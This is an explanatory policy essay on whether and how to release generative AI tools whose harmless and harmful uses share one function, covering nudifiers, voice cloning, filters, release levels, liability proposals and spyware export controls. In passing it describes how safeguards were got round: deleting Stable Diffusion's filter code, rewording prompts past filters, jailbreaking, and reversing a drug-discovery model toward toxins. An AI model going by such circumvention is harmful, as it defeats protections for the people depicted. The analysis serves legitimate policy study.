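# Deciding whether to release generative AI tools when harmless and harmful uses need the same function

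## When harmless and harmful use need the same function

Generative AI tools produce images, sound, video and text from a user's instructions, and many can also alter material the user supplies, such as a photograph or a voice recording. Film studios, advertisers, shops and ordinary people use them for work and amusement. Other people use them to make sexual pictures of classmates, imitate relatives in fraudulent phone calls and fabricate evidence. Policymakers have dealt for decades with dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications. Image and voice tools are an awkward case because the harmless and harmful uses often need the same function.

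Developers and regulators who want to prevent the harm usually put a gate in front of the capability. A gate is any condition on using the capability, such as a filter, a waiting list, an identity check or a licence.

### One request, three senders

An image editor may receive a photograph with the request "put this person in a swimsuit". Someone planning a holiday may send this request with a picture of herself, and a shop's try-on service may send it for a customer who wants to see how a garment looks. An abuser may send the same request with a picture copied from a stranger's social media account.

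Tools that change the clothes a person wears in a photo have both commercial and abusive uses. Google's *Virtual Apparel Try On tool comes to the UK and India* (2025) describes a service that shows shoppers in tops, dresses and jackets after they upload one photo. In the same month, Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, reported on an investigation by WIRED magazine. It found that users of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots had turned photos of fully clothed women into bikini pictures, often without the women's consent, and had traded prompts for doing so on Reddit.

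The three senders differ in whether the person in the photograph agreed, and neither the pixels nor the prompt can show that. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) warned that technical filters may be unable to tell consensual from non-consensual content. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) adds that whether a text answer does harm depends largely on context that the developer often lacks. For example, a question about how to break into a network may come from an intruder or from the staff who defend it.

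Google tries to limit misuse of its try-on tool partly through a rule about photos and partly by leaving out some clothing. Users may upload only their own photo or one they have permission to use, and they are "solely responsible" for having that permission. The tool doesn't support lingerie or bathing suits, so an honest customer can't use it to try on a swimsuit. That loss is small, but most restrictions impose some similar loss on honest users.

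The swimsuit request goes through a *shared interface*, meaning one function that takes the same inputs for both harmless and harmful uses. Voice cloning has one too. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes politicians who simulated their own voices to address voters in the voters' native languages, and robocalls that imitated President Biden in an apparent attempt to suppress votes in New Hampshire. Both uses require a sample of a politician's voice and a script. (Marchal, Xu and colleagues also object to the first use when the campaign does not disclose it.) For face-swapping, the survey *Generative AI in Depth* (2025) cites the digital recreation of Luke Skywalker in the television series *The Mandalorian*. The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user of that name who released face-swap videos in late 2017, mostly putting celebrities into pornography, as Raza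 (2026) recounts in *The Deepfakes We Missed*.

Some abusive requests look harmful. If someone types an actress's name and asks for explicit nudity, the operator has considerable evidence of abuse. The overlap between harmless and harmful use therefore varies, and it can be measured with basic probability theory.

### The arithmetic of a filter

Write x for everything that the gate's operator can observe about a request: the text, the photo, perhaps the age and history of the account. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds of abuse once the operator has seen x:

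odds of abuse after seeing x = prior odds of abuse × P(x | abuse) / P(x | benign)

The prior odds are the ratio of abusive to legitimate requests in the whole stream. P(x | abuse) is the probability that an abusive request looks like x, and P(x | benign) is the same probability for a legitimate one. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Suppose one request in 100 is abusive, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. If x is twenty times as common among abusive requests as among legitimate ones, the odds rise to 20 to 99, or about a 17% chance that the request is abusive. If x is equally common in both groups, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99.

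When the ratio is 1 for every x that the operator can observe, no filter does better than chance. A filter blocks some set of x's, and any such set contains the same share of the abusive requests as of the legitimate ones. Stopping 30% of the abuse therefore also blocks 30% of the legitimate use, the same result as blocking 30% of requests at random. A better classifier doesn't help, because the operator has no information that distinguishes abusive requests from legitimate ones.

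The operator must still decide whether to let the request through. Let p be the probability of abuse given x, H the harm from an abusive use and B the benefit from a legitimate one. Allowing the request brings an expected harm of pH and an expected benefit of (1 − p)B, so the operator should block when

pH > (1 − p)B

At p = 1%, a block is justified only if H exceeds 99 times B. With the more informative x from the earlier example, where p is about 17%, H need only exceed about 5 times B. Whether H exceeds 99 times B depends on the use. A restyled holiday photo briefly amuses its sender, and a fake nude passed around a school plausibly does more harm than 99 such photos do good. But a photographer who edits swimwear pictures for a living would lose more from a block, so in her case the same 1% may not justify one.

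The rule simplifies by assuming that a block makes the abuser give up and leaves the honest user with nothing. If the abuser can turn to another tool, H should include only the marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. B is also smaller when honest users have substitutes. The rule also puts harm and benefit on a single scale, although the benefit goes to the user and the harm falls on somebody who may never have used the tool. Readers who think nobody's body should be weighed against other people's entertainment will want a very large H or will reject the calculation altogether.

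### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders legitimate ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They compare how much harmful use a restriction prevents with how much legitimate use it prevents, and estimate the tradeoff by multiplying two ratios.

Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average value of a use)

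Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses)

Most of this is the blocking rule again, applied to a whole stream of requests. Misuses over uses are the prior odds, average harm over average value is H/B, and the two shares caught give the likelihood ratio of a flag from the filter. The last factor is an addition. It covers gates that hinder people without stopping them: a day's delay might spoil a prank and hardly trouble a film studio. When the whole product exceeds 1, the restriction prevents more harm than it costs in lost use. (One sentence in the paper defines the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, but the equation is the version that fits the argument.)

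In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 requests are abusive, and each does 50 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. A filter that catches 80% of the abuse and 4% of the legitimate use prevents as much harm as 4,000 legitimate uses do good, and it blocks 396 legitimate uses. The product is therefore about 10 and the filter is worth having, even though about five in six of the requests it blocks are legitimate. A filter that catches 80% of both groups prevents the same harm but blocks 7,920 legitimate uses, so the product falls to about 0.5.

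### What a gate can change

A gate can act on the same terms by changing the information available to the operator, the mix of users, the effort, money or risk that abuse involves for the abuser, or whether the function exists.

An operator who can't tell harmless requests from harmful ones with the information it has can ask for more, such as proof of identity or confirmation from the person in the photo. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking across many outputs from one user, since people who repeatedly produce suspicious material are more likely to be misusing the tool. A user's unverified statement that they have consent adds very little information, because an abuser will make it as readily as anyone else.

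Waiting lists, licences and checks against lists of known scammers lower the prior odds of abuse by screening people before they use the tool. If vetting cuts the abusive share from one in 100 to one in 1,000, blocking the function is justified only when the harm from an abusive use (H) exceeds 999 times the benefit of an honest one (B). Below that threshold, the operator can leave the function on for approved users. Honest people who fail the vetting or never apply lose access.

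People tempted to misuse a tool also weigh the result they hope for against the effort, the price and the chance of punishment. Bans, criminal penalties and watermarks that link a picture to an account deter some of them, which lowers the prior odds of misuse. These measures can score well on targetedness because the operator doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions in advance, and honest users lose little beyond some privacy. But they depend on somebody finding the abuse afterwards, when the victim has already suffered some of the harm.

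Finally, the developer can leave the function out, or train a model that performs it badly. This reduces both sides of the inequality to zero. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the training data of its image generator DALL-E 2, and Google's omission of swimwear is a smaller example. Anderljung and Hazell think this is the right choice for systems like DeepNude, an app made to remove people's clothing in pictures, because B is very small.

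### From withholding to open weights

How many of these measures a developer can use depends on how it releases the model. Solaiman sorts release methods into six levels of access, using systems released between 2018 and 2022 as examples.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example | What the developer can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or selected samples | Google's Imagen | Everything |
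| Gradual or staged | One step at a time | OpenAI's GPT-2 | The steps still to come |
| Hosted | A page or chat window for sending requests | Midjourney | Filters, logs, accounts |
| Cloud or API | A connection for other software, sometimes with further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Filters, logs, accounts, request limits |
| Downloadable | The model, without some components such as training data | Meta's OPT-175B | Mainly the terms of the licence |
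| Fully open | The model and all its components | BigScience's BLOOM | Very little |

Three terms recur in debates about these levels. *Staged release* means releasing a capability in steps, by model size, feature or group of users, with time between steps to study the effects. *Structured access* means letting people use a model through a service the developer controls, without giving them the model itself, as the hosted and cloud levels do. *Open weights* are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can run and change the model.

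The largest change in the table comes when users can download the model. Anderljung and Hazell note that users could disable the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code. Developers also don't always decide when a model becomes downloadable. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

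However, the number of people who can abuse a function depends on more than the level of access. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes availability from accessibility. Open weights may be useless to someone without the hardware or skill to run them, while a closed model with a simple chat window lets a very large public, including bad actors, use its functions.

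### What misuse people have recorded

In a 2024 study, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and two other Google units collected 191 cases of generative AI misuse from media reports between January 2023 and March 2024 and sorted them by tactic and goal. In nearly nine cases out of ten, people misused capabilities that the tools offered to everyone. Most of the rest were researchers' demonstrations of attacks on the models, and Marchal and colleagues found only two such attacks outside research. Impersonation was the most common tactic, with 56 instances, half of them in audio. Invented online personas followed with 48, and non-consensual sexual imagery of adults accounted for 24. The most common goals were swaying public opinion (27% of cases), profit (21%) and fraud (18%), while harassment accounted for about 6%.

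The tactics reported in *Mapping the misuse of generative AI* (Marchal and Xu, 2024) are better evidence than the proportions. Marchal and Xu concede that the press may favour sensational incidents, and fake images of a politician make the news more easily than fake images of a schoolgirl. Raza's later review of incidents from 2022 to 2026 points to a different ranking, with sexual images made by peers, voice-clone scams and emotionally manipulative fraud at the top. She found no documented case in which a deepfake video decided one of the major elections of 2024. In South Korea that year, sexual deepfakes affected more than 500 schools, and over 80% of the identified suspects were minors.

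*Non-consensual intimate material* means realistic sexual or nude depictions of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2.2% said that someone had generated such images of them. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports a figure of 7%, from a study of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States led by RMIT University in Australia. That study also counted sharing and threats to share, so comparing the two figures doesn't establish a rise. In the RMIT study, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported the abuse, although the safety report describes the harm as aimed overwhelmingly at women and girls. Sexual blackmail of men may explain part of the gap. Women in the RMIT study reported worse effects,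 including fear for their safety.

The evidence on children consists mainly of images that investigators have found. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British body that traces child sexual abuse material online, found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). Such counts can rise because investigators search more or because there is more abuse, and they do not show which tools the makers used.

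The harm from fraud is easier to measure in money. The FBI's internet crime centre reported AI separately for the first time in its figures for 2025. According to PPCLand, about a million complaints reported total losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million, including $632 million from investment scams. The FBI thinks the AI figures may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Victims who don't realise that a voice was cloned can't report it.

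None of these counts is enough to calculate p in the blocking rule, because p also depends on the number of legitimate uses of the same tool. That missing number hardly matters for a *nudifier*, an AI service that turns a photo of a clothed person into a nude or sexual image, since p must be close to 1. Indicator counted more than 10 million visits to ten leading nudifier sites in October 2025. For a general image editor, the number of legitimate uses matters a great deal. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reported that the chatbot Grok publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, but this total does not separate images that women requested of themselves from images that strangers requested of them.

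## Four answers to whether and how to release

When harmless and harmful uses need the same function, people mostly give one of four answers about what the developer should do. It can restrict who uses the function and how. It can release the function and leave platforms, police and courts to deal with abusers. It can release the function and accept responsibility for abuse it should have foreseen. Or it can decline to offer the function at all. Many people combine these answers, for example by supporting both free downloads of general image models and a ban on nudifiers.

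### Restrict the capability

Anderljung and Hazell divide every misuse into three stages, which they call the *Misuse Chain*. Someone acquires the capabilities that the misuse requires, the misuse does harm by some route, and other people respond. For a fake nude of a classmate, the stages and the possible interventions are these:

| Stage | What happens | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | A pupil gets a tool that can make the picture | Block sexual output, keep the weights private, vet users |
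| Harm | The picture reaches other people | Detect it on social media and remove or label it |
| Response | The school, the platform or the police find out | Close the account, prosecute, compensate the victim |

Early interventions are based on less information. A moderator can look at the finished picture and a court can hear from the person in it, but a developer has no picture or testimony to consider before releasing an image editor. Anderljung and Hazell therefore advise developers and policymakers to prefer the harm and response stages where possible, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of their paper. They would restrict the capability itself under three conditions.

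1. Interventions at the other stages are insufficient. It is hard to defend against a nuclear weapon and dangerous to rely on retaliation, so states try to limit who has one.
2. The potential harm is high. It may exceed the benefit of the tool, or it may be so severe that it justifies a costly effort to prevent it even when the tool does more good than harm. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery model so that it sought toxic molecules. Within hours, on a 2015 laptop, it had listed over 40,000.
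3. A targeted restriction exists, meaning one that hinders abusers and barely affects anyone else.

The paper's abstract joins the conditions with "and", but the summary recommends restrictions most strongly when "some or all" of them hold. The looser wording matters for images, where some of the conditions can hold without the others.

Anderljung and Hazell discuss harmful images, such as non-consensual pornography and fakes that mislead the public. People could fake photographs in Photoshop long before generative AI, but the work was slow and the results usually reached few viewers. Image generators removed most of the labour, and social media enlarged the audience. They think the obvious restriction, a filter on prompts, works badly. Someone who wants gore can ask for "a horse lying on its side in a puddle of red liquid", while a crude filter may block any prompt containing "breast stroke".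 In 2023, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 blocked a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They expected such filters to block many more honest requests than abusive ones.

They recommend measures that keep the function available and make abuse easier to trace. A hosted model can put an invisible watermark in every picture, which helps platforms identify the pictures. A developer who distributes weights can give each copy its own fingerprint, so that a picture can be traced to whoever received the copy that made it. The developer can also train a classifier to recognise a model's output and keep it private, because abusers who can't study the classifier will find it harder to evade. Anderljung and Hazell want developers to delay broad release until they have safeguards like these.

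Such measures work better against fake speeches than fake nudes. Labeling a fake speech warns viewers not to believe it, which undoes much of the harm. But classmates may know that a nude picture is fake and share it anyway, so the person in it is helped only if somebody removes the picture or catches the culprit.

Restrictions also have to work even against users who want to remove them, so *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of control. *Use controls* govern who may use a system and for what. A developer can build them into the software or into its own procedures. For example, it can keep a language model from being used for medical diagnosis by vetting customers instead of removing medical text from the training data. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop people from retraining the model to remove the use controls, or building a copy without them. Both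 kinds are much easier to maintain if the model stays on the developer's servers.

Shevlane considers publishing a model with a piece missing, and finds no "sweet spot" where users know enough for only the good uses. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the final code it needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online had the full chatbot, and the others had no working chatbot at all. A hosted service can distinguish more finely between uses. OpenAI sorted uses of GPT-3 into generally safe, forbidden and case-by-case, and it could watch for breaches and cut people off. It could also withdraw a capability that turned out to be harmful, which a developer can't do once people have downloaded the weights.

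Critics object that structured access concentrates power in a few companies. Shevlane answers that governments could set the rules of access, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or that an independent body could host many developers' models and decide who may use what. Shevlane also doubts that open release spreads power, because it lets people use a tool but gives them no say in how others use it. The main beneficiaries may be people who already have authority, such as employers, who can put their employees under AI surveillance when employees can't do the same to them.

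The point about authority applies better to workplace surveillance than to face-swapping, since a teenager can humiliate a classmate without rank or a budget. The proposals for outside oversight are more relevant to image tools, but they resolve the critics' objections only where a government or an independent body has taken on that oversight.

### Release it and act against abusers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model usually lacks the information to tell misuse from legitimate use, however carefully its developer trains it. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a link to a malicious web page. The email may read like an ordinary deadline reminder. The malicious part is on the web page, which the model never sees. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write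 emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defences at the point where attackers use the output, such as scanners that check incoming mail and blacklists of dangerous links.

They first listed intimate images as an exception, a type of content that, like sexual images of children, is bad whatever anyone does with it. A reader pointed out that a model can't know whether the person in the picture agreed, and they corrected the essay to say that a model can refuse non-consensual nudes only by refusing all intimate imagery. They call that blanket refusal a worthwhile tradeoff, which they would not say of refusing to write emails. They also report, from work with a larger group, that open models add substantially to the risk of non-consensual intimate images and little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. Their essay therefore supports the open release of text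 models much better than it supports the open release of an undressing function.

O'Keefe (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. They disagree less than the two titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also want models to refuse to generate sexual images of children.

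Supporters of open release also say that it helps defenders. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, security specialists have long debated attack tools and have generally concluded that people are better off when everyone has them than when only attackers do. Anderljung and Hazell accept the related point that society would be worse at finding faults in the most advanced models if fear of misuse kept academics away from them. This argument has less force for image abuse, because a woman whose photograph is online has no equivalent of the flaw that a company can fix once an attack tool exposes it.

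Open-source developers also question who would bear the burden of regulation. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* (2023) warned that the EU's draft AI Act might treat open projects far upstream of any user as if they were commercial products. GitHub, which hosts code, made this case with EleutherAI, Hugging Face and others, and said that such rules would not suit individual developers and non-profit researchers. Hugging Face also signed Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025), an open letter to the EU's leaders, as did the French model developer Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators.

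American civil-liberties groups start from free speech. In *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Speech*, Coleman (2026) told Kentucky legislators on behalf of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) that AI is a tool of expression and that the First Amendment protects people who build and use it. Coleman warned that laws requiring identity checks, labels or watermarks carry a substantial constitutional risk, and wanted legislators to begin with existing law on fraud, defamation, consumer protection and civil rights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, notes that 48 states already criminalise distributing intimate images without consent, and urges Congress to build on those laws.

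Their main target in 2026 has been the NO FAKES Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced around midyear. It would give everyone a property right in digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and create liability for offering a tool "primarily designed" to make unauthorised replicas. Inserra (2026), in *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, imagines a tool that animates old photos without the consent of everyone in them. Anyone pictured could file a notice and get the tool shut down, and open-source projects and small companies could least afford the cost.

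Inserra overstates the bill at one point by describing it as a ban on any tool *capable* of making a replica. EFF acknowledges the narrower wording but calls it "cold comfort", because a mere allegation would be enough to target a developer. The video game industry's trade association has a similar worry. It is quoted in ITIF's *The NO FAKES Act needs changes to protect video games* as complaining that the bill does not adequately separate tools built for harmful replicas from other tools. Writing for EFF, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the real injury is to privacy, and that studios and record labels would make performers sign away the new property right.

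Open release is risky because abuse can take little effort. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. The Next Web reported that seven of the top nine undressed a woman when given a plain six-word prompt, and that only 3% of the audited tools had any moderation.

Supporters of open release would answer that legal action should target whoever made the picture. xAI, the company behind Grok, has begun suing users who it alleges bypassed its technical blocks to make sexual images of people without their consent, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

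But xAI hosts its model, so it can keep records of what people ask for. Narayanan and Kapoor think using such records to identify abusers afterwards is far easier than making the model itself safe. Nobody keeps such records when a person runs a downloaded model at home.

The civil-liberties groups also want limits on tracing people. They oppose a provision of NO FAKES that would let a court clerk unmask an anonymous user on a complainant's word, and Inserra prefers the stricter tests that judges now apply. Those tests protect whistleblowers and critics of governments. They also require the victim of a fake nude to persuade a judge before finding out whom to sue.

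### Release it and make the provider answer for foreseeable abuse

Anderljung and Hazell argue that a law can make a company that enables misuse invest in preventing it. Their example is an American law that lets people whose credit cards are stolen dispute unauthorised charges above $50. The bank did not commit the theft, but the law gives it a reason to spend money on security. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, because they profit from the beneficial ones. They would require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor misuse and report it.

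AlgorithmWatch, a human-rights organisation, has developed a version of this for sexual deepfakes. In *Addition to the AI Act* (April 2026), Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann welcomed the EU's plan to add such deepfakes to the practices that the AI Act prohibits. They wanted rules for *providers*, who put an AI system on the market, and *deployers*, who use one. Existing EU law mostly dealt with the spread of images on platforms, and national criminal laws varied widely.

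Under Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann's proposal, a company would be liable if its system made sexual deepfakes easier to create and the company neither installed adequate safeguards nor took corrective action after misuse. Regulators would look at the system's functions, possible applications, objectives and training data. Companies would have to apply safeguards to the underlying model as well as to prompts, keep testing them, and let users report weaknesses. Apps that edit pictures, video or sound would need consent from any real person depicted, with exceptions for art and satire. They don't explain how an app would verify that consent.

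Much of the brief concerns what providers should not be held responsible for. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann accept that nobody can rule out jailbreaking (getting round a system's restrictions), and they would not ban a system whose restrictions people can bypass only "with considerable effort". They want liability to move to anyone who builds an application on another company's model and removes the protections. They also ask legislators to consider extra protection for open-source developers who take reasonable precautions. AlgorithmWatch had already shown its support for open AI by signing Mozilla's letter five months earlier.

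These limits conflict when a safeguard is very easy to remove, as the filter in early versions of Stable Diffusion was. The provider of such a model has done too little under the "considerable effort" test, but the rule about stripped-out protections puts the fault on whoever removed the filter, who may be anonymous. The demand for safeguards inside the model suggests a way to decide, since a developer who keeps sexual images out of the training data has done more than one who attaches a removable filter.

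Tech Policy Press' *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain* raised a related problem with the drafts before the EU's legislators. Because no safeguard stops every abusive image, the drafts prohibited only systems without effective safeguards, but they gave little detail on what would be sufficient. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann agree that safeguards can't be expected to be perfect, but their own terms, "adequate" and "reasonable", also leave regulators to decide what is sufficient.

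FIRE objects to making developers broadly liable in advance for whatever a model might produce, because it expects this to chill lawful expression. The objection applies less to AlgorithmWatch's version, since a careful provider isn't liable. But a provider that can't tell whether a regulator will find its safeguards adequate still has a reason to block too much.

Others would hold app stores responsible as well as the companies that make the tools. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, joined a coalition of 55 civil-society organisations that asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. Their app stores carry dozens of apps that can make such images, and the coalition says the two companies profit from the abuse. Civil-liberties groups evidently don't all agree that legal action should target only users.

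### Do not offer the function

Senator Erin Maye Quade of Minnesota wants companies to turn off the undressing function. In 2025 she proposed penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. According to Insurance Journal's *Minnesota Bill Aims to Combat Sexually Explicit, AI-Generated Deepfakes* (2025), she argued that the images harm people by existing, even if no one shares them.

If she is right, the harm is done once the picture exists, so the Misuse Chain has almost no gap between capability and harm. A platform that later removes the picture only keeps the harm from growing, and a law against distribution doesn't cover someone who makes such a picture and keeps it. Anderljung and Hazell's condition that other interventions are insufficient would then hold for nudifiers. Since these tools have few legitimate uses, the other two conditions would hold as well.

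Minnesota passed its nudification ban in 2026, with 197 legislators in favour and one against (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Judge denies X.AI's attempt to stop Minnesota's AI nudification ban*). According to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*, anyone who controls a website, app or program "must not allow" a user to nudify an image with it. Advertising such a service is also illegal, and a person depicted can sue for up to three times the actual damages. MPR News describes the forbidden result as a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part absent from the original photo. An operator can check for that without knowing whether the person agreed, which most filters cannot determine. However, the law also appears to forbid such images when the person in them has agreed.

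The law exempts software that requires substantial technical or artistic skill from a human creator. It therefore targets tools that make the pictures easy to produce. Anderljung and Hazell also thought this ease was what had changed since Photoshop.

Many organisations want similar laws elsewhere. Thorn, which works against child sexual exploitation, signed a joint statement calling on governments to ban the development, distribution and commercial use of nudifying tools within two years. Eurochild (2026) and other children's-rights groups asked the European Parliament to write a ban into the AI Act. Euronews (2026) reported that more than 100 bodies, including the European Commission and Interpol, had called for outlawing the tools.

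xAI is challenging Minnesota's law as a restriction on free speech. A federal judge refused to stop the law, but on 2 October 2026 an appeals court put it on hold while the case continues. The company says that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against such pictures, and the state replies that products like it generate a "staggering amount" of child sexual abuse material. The words "must not allow" are hard on a general image editor. The Legislature's summary mentions no allowance for a company with good safeguards that fail once, whereas AlgorithmWatch would excuse one. A company facing $500,000 per failure may decide to stop editing pictures of people in Minnesota.

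The case for withholding voice cloning is weaker. The Decoder's *AI voice clones without regulation pose more social risks than benefits* reports that Amelia Tyler, the narrator of the video game *Baldur's Gate 3*, heard a clone of her voice read out rape pornography during a livestream, after viewers typed the text into a speech generator. The article also cites phone fraud and election deception, and concludes that the risks seem to outweigh the benefits. It acknowledges that cloning can preserve the voices of people with vocal disorders, such as the actor Val Kilmer. It doesn't count uses on either side, and its headline limits the claim to unregulated cloning. Tyler wants a ban on cloning actors' voices without their consent, which would still let people with permission use the function.

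Withholding a function may also achieve little if only one developer does it. When OpenAI held back its voice cloner, Voice Engine, The Decoder wrote that it mattered little, because open-source and commercial products could already clone a voice from a few seconds of audio. Campaigners against nudifiers address this problem by calling for everyone to stop at the same time. Thorn asks app stores, hosting services and search engines to remove the tools, and payment companies to cut off the tools' income.

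### Where they part

The four answers conflict on five points that evidence can help to settle.

- Can a rule define the harmful tool? Bans and provider liability both depend on phrases such as "primarily designed" or "adequate safeguards". A loose definition catches photo restorers and game studios, while a tight one invites sellers to rename their products. Governments ran into the same trouble when they tried to define intrusion software for export control.
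- Does delay help? Anderljung and Hazell would postpone broad release until detection tools are ready. The wait is worthwhile only if somebody builds and adopts those tools in the meantime, and every month of it costs honest users something.
- Do filters or checks on people work? Advocates of restriction and of provider liability need at least one of them to separate abusers from everyone else at a tolerable cost. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model can do it, and Coleman thinks the American constitution stands in the way of many identity checks.
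- Who should answer for abuse? Candidates include the user, the company that runs the service, the developer of the underlying model, whoever removed its safeguards, and the app store. Users are the most to blame and often the hardest to find.
- Does one developer's restraint matter? If abusers can switch to another tool within minutes, the developer's honest customers bear most of the cost of its restraint. If many abusers act on impulse and give up when the nearest tool refuses, a single refusal can prevent a good deal of harm.

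## Can a rule define the harmful tool? Export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the 41 governments of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to put spyware under export control. They needed a definition that an exporter could apply to a product, and they defined the software by what it does to a computer. Security researchers objected that their own tools do the same things, and governments spent the next eight years correcting the rules.

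### Why governments acted in 2013

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that keep a common list of weapons and dual-use goods and require a licence to export them. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, stresses that a licence requirement is not a ban and that the list has no legal force of its own. Members agree on the list by consensus and then write it into national law. The United States, Russia, Turkey and nearly every EU state belong, but China and Brazil do not.

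During the Arab Spring, evidence emerged that a French company had supplied internet-monitoring equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Spyware sold to governments was also being discovered. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) recounts allegations that someone had used FinFisher, a commercial spyware product, against 77 computers in Bahrain, some belonging to prominent human-rights lawyers, activists and politicians. France backed the new export control on equipment for monitoring whole networks, and Britain led the work on spyware.

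Privacy International, a campaign group, had pressed the British government to act. It argued that nobody should sell surveillance tools to governments that will use them for repression, and that licensing would make a secretive trade somewhat more open. But it had also fought export restrictions on encryption in the 1990s, and it saw that spyware would be hard to define for the new restrictions. A control list must specify each product clearly and objectively, and spyware relies on the same techniques as ordinary commercial software.

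### The definition, element by element

*Intrusion software* is software "specially designed or modified" to get past a device's defences and then interfere with the device. The definition has two parts, each with two alternatives:

(avoids monitoring tools OR defeats protective countermeasures) AND (extracts or modifies data OR changes how a program runs)

Each element describes something that spyware does and that, as the examples in the last column show, defenders also do. Most of the examples come from Bratus (2015), written by a computer scientist at Dartmouth College.

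| Element | Meaning | In spyware | In defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids monitoring tools | Escapes antivirus programs, firewalls and similar software | Hides from the target's antivirus program | A hired tester imitates a stealthy attacker |
| Defeats protective countermeasures | Gets round techniques that keep code running safely, such as a sandbox, which confines a program | Breaks out of the phone's sandbox | An update tool bypasses the protections of old software that its maker no longer supports |
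| Extracts or modifies data | Takes information from the device or alters it | Copies messages | A Cisco tool pulls the decryption key out of ransomware so that victims can recover their files |
| Changes how a program runs | Diverts it from its standard path so that it follows outside instructions | Obeys a distant operator | An early Windows firewall installs itself by patching the core of the operating system |

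The definition explicitly excludes debuggers, tools for reverse engineering, software that enforces copyright, and programs that owners install to track lost devices.

The definition does not mention whether the device's owner agreed, so it covers a tester's software even when the client has paid for the break-in. Ann Ganzer, who led the American delegation, told a U.S. House hearing in January 2016 that the negotiators had meant to cover purpose-built suites that let an operator take data or issue commands "without the systems owner's knowledge", but the text does not include that condition.

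The negotiators did not require a licence for intrusion software itself. Wolf (2016), in *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*, a statement to the same hearing by the American official responsible for export controls, explains that anyone with an infected computer might otherwise become an exporter by forwarding an email. The controls fell on the things around it:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
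- "technology", which in export law means technical know-how, for developing intrusion software

The FinFisher program hidden on a dissident's phone was therefore exempt, but the seller needed a licence for the software that created the program, installed it through fake websites and updates, and sent it commands. However, the technology entry covered unpublished know-how for writing the exempt program, so a researcher who could send malware to a colleague abroad without a licence might need one to explain how to make it.

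### The American proposal of 2015

EU members' controls took effect in January 2015. The United States moved more slowly because officials at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had begun to worry that the technology entry might harm the country's own cyber defences. On 20 May 2015 they published a proposal and asked for comments by 20 July. Wolf called it unprecedented to publish control-list entries as a proposal instead of a final rule.

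*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (Federal Register, 2015) required a licence to send the controlled items to any country except Canada. It removed nearly all the usual licence exceptions, including the one for mass-market software. BIS promised to look favourably on exports to most foreign subsidiaries of American companies, to business partners in close allies, and to the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. BIS would judge other applications case by case, partly on human-rights grounds, and could ask to see the source code.

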